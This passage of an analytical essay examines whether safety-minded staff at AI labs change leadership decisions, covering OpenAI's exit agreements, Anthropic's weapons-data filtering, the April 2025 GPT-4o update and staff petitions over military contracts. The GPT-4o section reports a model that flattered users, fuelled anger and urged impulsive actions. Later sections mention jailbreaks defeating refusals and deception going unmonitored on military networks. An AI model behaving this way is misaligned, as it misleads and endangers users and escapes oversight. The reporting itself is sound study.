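A departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release or lose those shares. Vox revealed on 17 May 2024, in a report quoted by Willison (2024), that the release came with a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI and that the employee could not even acknowledge the ban existed. Because of this secrecy, people thinking of joining OpenAI could not hear about the arrangement from those who had left, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they were bound by a contract. The agreements may also have mattered in November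 2023, since former staff who shared the directors' low opinion of Altman would have risked their shares by saying so.

Kokotajlo helped break the secrecy by refusing to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the shares, which he estimated at 85% or more of his family's wealth. Only seven people had publicly said that the terms did not bind them, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that tracked who could speak.

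The day after Vox's story, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that the company was already fixing the paperwork and that any worried former employee could contact him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

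Vox then obtained the documents. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman and Kwon had both signed papers containing provisions for taking back equity, and Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel shares or block their sale. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about the provisions. It doesn't prove that he lied, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read, but he is responsible either way.

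The documents also showed that OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. It gave some of them seven days and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. It told one who held out that he could be unable to sell his shares in future tender offers. Some exit papers with the restrictive terms were dated 29 April, less than three weeks before the story broke, which fits poorly with Altman's assurance that the company was already fixing the problem.

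On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kwon apologised for the distress. These steps went much further than Altman's offer to help anyone who got in touch. However, OpenAI did not promise to keep letting former employees sell shares on equal terms, saying only that it did not expect to change that practice.

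### The Right to Warn letter

Some of the former staff then asked for more. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that governments had little oversight of AI companies, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because they cover illegal acts and many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal. The signers asked companies to make four commitments:

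- not to ban criticism about risk or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. Kokotajlo and four other former OpenAI employees signed under their own names. One signer was a current Google DeepMind employee. Three leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

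Seven months earlier, nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later letter's organisers may have approached only people they trusted, and a threat to resign is safer when everyone makes it. It still gives some idea of how few OpenAI employees would risk signing a letter about safety, even anonymously.

OpenAI told the New York Times that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and others, but it did not accept the demands. Google declined to comment. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who also worried about AGI, told the signers they were making a serious error. He argued that lab staff had always been free to talk publicly about catastrophe, with their leaders' support, on the understanding that they did not leak. He said that letting safety staff publish confidential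 material on their own judgement could be dangerous and would destroy that trust. Mowshowitz thought the first three demands should be uncontroversial but accepted that the fourth was "asking a lot". If companies expect safety staff to leak, they may stop hiring them or keep them away from sensitive projects.

The campaign also made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Confidentiality agreements may explain why the signers said so little, but a company can easily ignore a complaint without details. The first demand largely repeated what OpenAI had already conceded in May.

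### Why leadership gave way on only one dispute

Press exposure alone cannot explain the difference between the two disputes. Kahn's story about OpenAI's broken pledge of compute for safety appeared on 21 May, four days after Vox's first report on the exit agreements, and both stories embarrassed the company. Two days later, OpenAI released former staff from obligations in those agreements, but it didn't restore the safety team or its compute.

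The exit agreements affected far more people than the amount of compute Superalignment received. An engineer who dismissed AI risk as science fiction had as much reason to be furious about the agreements as Kokotajlo did. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company, and Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the story came out. About 25 people stood to gain directly from more compute for Superalignment, and any chips given to that team would be unavailable to others.

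OpenAI also lost little by giving way on the agreements. By its own account it had never cancelled anyone's shares, so it gave up a threat and some control over its reputation. Providing the full 20% would have taken a large amount of compute, its scarcest resource. The evidence about the agreements was much harder to dismiss, because Vox had obtained signed documents, while Kahn's reporting on the 20% relied on anonymous sources and a promise with at least three possible meanings.

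Fear of losing recruits probably played a part, because OpenAI was competing for researchers who could easily go elsewhere, and the risk of losing shares they had earned would make the company less attractive. But neither Altman nor Kwon gave this as a reason, and leadership may have worried as much about current staff, legal trouble or press coverage.

The order of events suggests that publicity made a private grievance widely shared. The provision had been in place for about five years, and staff pressure became visible only after Vox's report. Kwon claimed that the team noticed the problem about a month before the report, which would have been in April, around when Kokotajlo was refusing to sign. His refusal may have prompted the discovery. OpenAI might then have rewritten the standard form without any press coverage, but it seems unlikely that it would have released hundreds of former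 employees from agreements that barred them from complaining.

Risk-aware staff deserve some of the credit for the change to the exit agreements. Someone who cared mainly about money would have signed, as most people did, and the terms might have stayed secret for years. But Kokotajlo worked on governance, so he was safety staff rather than capabilities staff, and he got this result by leaving. The change made it easier to warn the public about dangerous decisions, but it did not alter any decision about a model.

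### Who was left to object

The departures removed many of the people most likely to resist leadership later. Aschenbrenner had refused, despite pressure, to sign the letter calling for Altman's return. He said the most senior of the others who refused were Leike and Andrej Karpathy, another prominent researcher. Both had left by June 2024. Kokotajlo said that those who still focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized" and that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the risks. He also warned that the majority's opinions and everyone's incentives shape which views people at a lab consider reasonable. Hirschman feared a similar outcome when the people who care most leave first.

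Some former Superalignment researchers moved to other OpenAI teams where they could do similar work, and other staff still worked on the safety of current models. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. New people could in principle have replaced those who left, but they would have started without the standing of a co-founder or a team head.

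Some former employees kept objecting after they left. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Under the old exit agreements, anyone who had signed would have risked their shares by joining the brief. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI but wished he had left sooner.

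## Routine technical choices: filtered training data and the GPT-4o update of 2025

In the OpenAI disputes of 2023 and 2024, staff depended on leadership for what they wanted, such as computing power, their shares or the return of their chief executive. Engineers make routine technical choices without asking permission, and two cases from 2025 test how much difference a worried engineer can make through those choices. At Anthropic, researchers tried keeping weapons information out of a model's training data. At OpenAI, staff who tried a new version of ChatGPT before release thought it felt wrong, and the company released it anyway.

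### Removing weapons information

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. A few of those documents would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Labs usually deal with this after pretraining, by training the model to refuse dangerous questions or by running a second program that blocks harmful answers. But the knowledge stays in the model, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget this knowledge, but the methods tend to leave some of it behind or damage other abilities.

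Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful documents before training started, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. To do this, they needed a classifier, a program that scores each document for harmfulness, so they could drop everything above a chosen threshold. They compared six methods. The method that needed the least computation searched for names from a list of dangerous items. For the most accurate method, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models, a written description of the forbidden content and asked it to judge each document.

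No labelled set of documents existed for testing the classifiers, so the researchers made one. They had a version of Claude without the usual refusals answer questions about weapons, and had the ordinary version answer harmless questions about chemistry and biology. The Sonnet classifier got an F1 score of 0.96 on this set. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of the documents it flags that are harmful.) But running Sonnet on the whole collection would have taken far too much compute. A much smaller model, which the team had trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to be practical.

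The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the unfiltered documents and the other on the filtered ones. They topped up the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. They then gave both models multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science, where random guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing.

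The drop is smaller than that figure suggests. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, these scores mean it knew about 12 answers in 100 without the filter and about 8 with it. But the filter seems to have done almost no harm to the model's other abilities. At the threshold the team chose, the filtered model did not do significantly worse on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or maths.

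So filtering worked somewhat on a medium-sized model that knew little about weapons to begin with. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by training the model further or pasting documents into a prompt. Later work gives some reason to expect more from the method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested the removal of medical knowledge, filtering fragments of text rather than whole documents, and found that filtering works better on larger models. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, still small by commercial standards, filtering multiplied the computing power needed to learn the removed subject by about 7,000.

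The Anthropic team also tried a two-step filter that combined its two best classifiers, but this slightly increased the model's dangerous knowledge, probably because the real documents were too different from the synthetic ones in the classifier test. A team that only wanted to tell its managers it had a filter could have stopped at the classifier scores and missed the failure. It is unclear whether researchers need to fear catastrophe to also test the model itself, or just need to be good at research.

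### Who was responsible for the filter

Eleven people published the experiment on Anthropic's alignment research blog. One was Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI 15 months earlier after struggling to get computing power for his team. At Anthropic, he and his co-authors had enough to pretrain several models from scratch. But publication on the alignment blog suggests that safety staff did the work, so it is weak evidence about what risk-aware capabilities staff achieve.

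Chen and colleagues also tied the project to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published policy on what safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, so the work wasn't purely their own initiative. As they describe it, the policy commits the company to limiting how much its models spread harmful information. Anthropic could try to meet that commitment just by blocking dangerous answers, so it seems that the goal came from company policy and the researchers chose how to pursue it. The policy probably made the project easier to get approved, because nobody had to argue from scratch that weapons information was the company's problem.

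Chen and colleagues did not say whether any released Claude model uses the filter. In February 2026 Anthropic published a list of its more capable models' safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including programs that block answers in real time, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft. Filtered pretraining data is not on the list, but the company redacted one item entirely. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a public document on the models' training and testing, Anthropic mentioned "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The classification might filter out weapons content or just spam.

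OpenAI has been clearer about its own models. When it released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, in August 2025, it disclosed that it had filtered the pretraining data with the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper, adds that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the month Leike resigned. OpenAI, which he thought was neglecting safety, had therefore apparently built a weapons filter for its flagship model more than a year before Anthropic published its experiment.

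EleutherAI, an outside nonprofit research group, had the same idea. Its paper *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter that screened more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A search for about 6,000 suspicious terms cleared roughly 90% of the documents, which left far fewer for a slower classifier to check. Chen and colleagues cite this work as concurrent with theirs.

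The filter probably did not depend on any particular person at Anthropic, since three organisations built one and it was cheap. It is much harder to say what would have happened if nobody who worries about AI-assisted weapons had ever worked in AI. Some company would presumably still have wanted to avoid headlines about a chatbot and a nerve agent, but it might have settled for having the chatbot refuse such requests.

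### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out an update that made the model far too eager to please. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

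Risk-aware researchers fear that a model trained on signs of human approval will learn to get approval by whatever means work. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, is a mild version of this problem. A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid.

The cause was ordinary engineering choices. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like it. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which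 had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, so training favours honesty. The engineers then add a thumbs signal that gives the honest answer 2 points and the flattering one 5. The flattering answer now totals 9 points and the honest one 8, so training favours flattery, although the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

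The best account of what happened next is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

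HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it comes across. A member of the team said they found that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

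OpenAI's account is milder. The company said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that some thought the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the team talked about sycophancy on Slack but reported it as a problem of tone. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in making the warning sound vague, and the employees had an interest in making it sound prescient. In both accounts, testers had doubts before the release and the company knew about them.

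OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision. In 2023 Turley had brought in an audience measurement company, despite scepticism from some researchers who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it.

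Users began complaining immediately. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. Testers had made much the same complaint as the users, and leadership acted on it once customers made it in public.

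The rollback also went only as far as a version from late March, called GG, although GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It did not introduce a less validating default, GPT-5, until August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH lasted only about four days and can't explain most of these cases, so the decision to return to GG may have mattered more than the release of HH. GPT-4o stayed available in some form until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

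The staff whom leadership overruled were not obviously risk-aware in the relevant sense. Model Behavior had made ChatGPT warmer over the years, and its members may have objected to HH only because they thought it was bad work. But this makes the case more discouraging for the claim, because if the team in charge of tone couldn't delay a release over its tone, an engineer with a vaguer worry about where such training leads would probably have done no better.

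### Measurements and reasons to stop

Engineers have a lot of control over what a model learns and what the company measures. In Anthropic's experiment, someone had to set the threshold above which the filter would drop a document. If an engineer lowers it slightly, the filter removes more weapons information and perhaps some legitimate biology. A chief executive won't have a view on whether the threshold should be 0.939. Engineers at OpenAI similarly decided how much a thumbs-up should count.

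Managers decide what counts as a reason to stop a launch. In April 2025 a tester's bad feeling about the GPT-4o update wasn't enough to stop OpenAI's managers, but a bad test score might have been. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although some of its researchers were working on related problems and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. If an OpenAI engineer had built one in March and added it to the standard set, managers who trusted numbers over impressions would have seen a poor score for HH when they decided whether to launch it. Probably the most promising version of the claim is that engineers who decide what the company measures can influence launch decisions without attending the meetings where they are made.

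Even then, leadership has to agree that a bad score blocks a release. OpenAI already had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but said it had used them mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. Staff also have to respond to warnings. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI did not act on an alert.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as possible reasons to block a launch, and would block one based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to try some updates with volunteers first. These changes would have given Model Behavior much of what it lacked in April. However, the company didn't say who would weigh testers' impressions against good A/B results, and commercial pressure continued. In October 2025,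 Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI had a similar case in 2020. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, was alarmed that vulnerable people were confiding in Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. She tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about the issue in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Researchers run tests like Krueger's as part of their ordinary work, but the ban was the company's decision,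 and by late 2025 OpenAI was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adults.

Defaults can also go wrong by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking of biological weapons questions on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models, and also turned off logging. About 50,000 people had access, and nobody fixed the problem for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many Anthropic employees worried about this danger, but none of them checked the setting in time.

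### Why successes stay hidden

Outsiders know about HH because it failed after its release to millions of people. If the Model Behavior team had persuaded managers not to release it, OpenAI would have released a different candidate, and there would have been no post-mortem or newspaper investigation. Outsiders would also not hear about an engineer who noticed a bad reward signal and fixed it the next day, and she might not remember it herself a year later.

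Labs also have reasons to keep quiet about successes. Stella Biderman, an AI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that companies avoid revealing how they pretrain their models because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. They could easily filter out dangerous text, she said, "and who knows if they do it". Describing a safeguard may also help people defeat it. Partly for this reason, Anthropic redacted parts of the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, although all full-time employees can read the whole document.

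Failures now become public in more ways. Anthropic disclosed the contractor problem in a public risk report. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed six incidents of worrying model behaviour under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Courts and regulators can also demand records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena covering sycophancy in June 2026.

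Outsiders can't sensibly estimate how often worried engineers improve a lab's routine choices, because they would have seen much the same thing last year whether those engineers had improved fifty choices or none. Some worried engineers are probably doing far more good than anyone can see. But quiet mistakes are hard to see too, and Anthropic itself said that the contractor problem made it more likely that there were similar ones it didn't know about. Labs also like to publicise safety work when it makes them look responsible. The subpoenaed records may eventually show who objected to HH and who overruled them, but they are much less likely to show how often an engineer fixed a problem before anyone had to object.

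## Staff petitions on military use: Google in 2018, Google and OpenAI in 2026

Petitions are much easier to study than routine engineering choices, because anyone can count the signatures and see what leadership does next. Google's staff petitioned against a military contract in 2018 and won. Staff at Google and OpenAI petitioned over military use in 2026, and both companies signed deals with the Pentagon anyway.

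The signers of these petitions mostly feared that governments would use AI to kill people or spy on citizens, and only a few worried that AI would escape human control. The petitions therefore show how much power staff have over executive decisions, but provide little evidence about whether fear of an AI catastrophe changes those decisions.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major attempt to deploy AI with the help of technology companies. The military's 1,100 drones recorded a vast amount of video, and Google supplied machine learning to help analysts identify what was in it. The Pentagon wanted this partly to target air strikes against Islamic State. Google tried to hide its role behind a contractor, but journalists revealed it in March 2018.

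Nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Nearly a dozen resigned, and Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would complete the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it.

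The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year. So leadership had planned to expand the work but gave it up after staff objected. Other people objected too, including more than 700 academics who signed their own letter, but it seems very unlikely that Google would have dropped the contract over bad press if its employees had not cared.

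Google then published AI principles, promising not to apply AI to weapons meant mainly to hurt people, or to surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Later in 2018 it dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract because of these principles, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by Turner, a former research scientist there. That year, DeepMind and several senior people, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

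The protest changed Google's decision, but the military still got its software because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Google's promise about weapons lasted nearly seven years, until 4 February 2025, when Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with those changes.

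Google had also made another protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company later shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", according to documents Biddle obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

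In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop both limits and allow "any lawful purpose". Legal experts told Fortune that American agencies may lawfully buy data about citizens from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Thursday 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

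The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and applied the label, which it had used only against foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and a judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

Anthropic lost a lot by refusing, but its refusal is weak evidence that staff restrain leadership, because its leaders already held the view staff would have wanted them to hold. The limits were in the contract before any of the 2026 staff letters, and Amodei had long argued for strict limits on AI, as Fortune (2026) noted a week before the deadline. His employees might have revolted if he had given in, and he may have known that, but there is no public sign that anyone had to persuade him to refuse.

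Anthropic did not oppose military work in general either. Amodei stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) During the dispute, Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

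### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. Organisers who said they had no ties to any AI company launched an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", for the staff of both. It accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. It asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the military use their models for two purposes:

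- mass surveillance within the United States
- killing people autonomously, without human oversight

The letter's reasoning was good. The Pentagon can take the work to a rival if one lab refuses, but not if they all do. But the letter did not cover xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Lee (2026) reported that 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by Friday 27 February. A day later, 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the combined total eventually reached almost a thousand.

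Google had about 187,000 employees and OpenAI somewhat fewer than 10,000. On the day of the deadline, fewer than one in 1,000 Google employees and roughly one in 200 OpenAI employees had signed. When OpenAI staff circulated a letter in November 2023 demanding Altman's return, 97% of them had signed it by the end of the first day.

These figures probably understate how much AI researchers cared. Most Google employees have no part in building its AI models, and a count taken after a day or two misses people who had not yet heard of the letter. Alex Turner, the research scientist who wrote the essay about leaving DeepMind, organised a separate petition among the company's AI staff that week and got about 250 signatures in a day or two.

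### OpenAI's deal and its revision

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It published some of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the military use the models for "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

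OpenAI claimed to have stronger protections than Anthropic ever had. It said it would keep its own safety filters, involve its own security-cleared staff, and run the models only in the cloud, where they could not control a weapon directly. It also said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The restriction covers personal data that the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal.

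Some OpenAI staff dissented openly, so staff can claim some credit for the revision. But customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and outside critics were publicly attacking the wording. It's not possible to separate the effects of these pressures, and losing customers may well have worried Altman more than the 93 signatures.

The concession was also partial. OpenAI announced no change to the clause on weapons, and said the Pentagon already shared its view on domestic surveillance. If so, the Pentagon gave up little by accepting the new wording. Staff had asked leadership to refuse the Pentagon's demands alongside Google, but got a clearer version of a contract OpenAI had already agreed to. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal on 7 March, after OpenAI had announced the new wording. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and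 lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

Even the published clauses may give an incomplete picture. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). An employee deciding whether to resign over the contract would have had trouble finding out what was in it.

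### The campaign inside Google

Turner's campaign at Google came close to a direct test of Bahat's argument that labs must listen to the few people they cannot replace. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care very much if it lost a handful of stars, or perhaps just one.

Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean was roughly the company's thirtieth employee and had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Few, if any, capabilities staff had more leverage. Turner hoped Dean would tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would leave if the company signed.

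On 9 March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief (a court submission by people who are not parties to the case) in support of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that they signed in a personal capacity.

According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and the brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. The 2018 protest evidently still weakened the military's trust in Google eight years later. Turner had recruited Dean and several other signers, so he can reasonably claim to have contributed to the delay.

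Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body for military deals. He suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the suggestion. Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who referred Turner to their juniors and never gave him an answer. Through March, senior managers kept assuring him that leadership would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

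On 27 April news broke that more than 600 Google employees had written to Pichai asking him to refuse classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day, a person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Turner learned of the deal from a group chat just before midnight.

Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said the contract also requires Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He saw no such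 requirement in the published part of OpenAI's contract, so Google's staff seem to have ended up with weaker terms than OpenAI's.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A spokesperson said the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of firms that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The staff letter grew to about a thousand signatures but had no visible effect on the contract.

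Several people resigned. Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, also quit, saying that management had lost its moral compass. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

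Dean left in August to found a startup with three colleagues. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, so Turner was probably right that Google badly wanted Dean to stay. But Dean said the team wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon deal.

Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal and guesses that he never threatened to leave over it, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding limits. That inference is shaky because Dean could have threatened to leave in private and Pichai could have refused to give in. Dean, Google's most valuable engineer, publicly disagreed with the Pentagon's demands and the company accepted them anyway, but nobody outside Google knows whether he used his full leverage.

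Turner does connect the contract to loss of control. Researchers can often catch a model planning something deceptive by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. On an isolated military network, Google's staff can't read this text, and by default the military will not have people trained to do so. Deception would therefore be harder to catch there. This is a serious point, but Turner's campaign began with an objection to Google's sales to immigration agencies, after federal officers killed two people in January.

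### Why the result changed

The outcomes differed much more than the money at stake did.

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures around the time of the decision | About 4,000 | 47 to 93 | About 600 |
| Share of staff | About 5% | Up to about 1% | About 0.3% |
| Value of the contract | $9 million, expected to reach $250 million a year | Up to $200 million under the 2025 contract | Up to $200 million under the 2025 contract |
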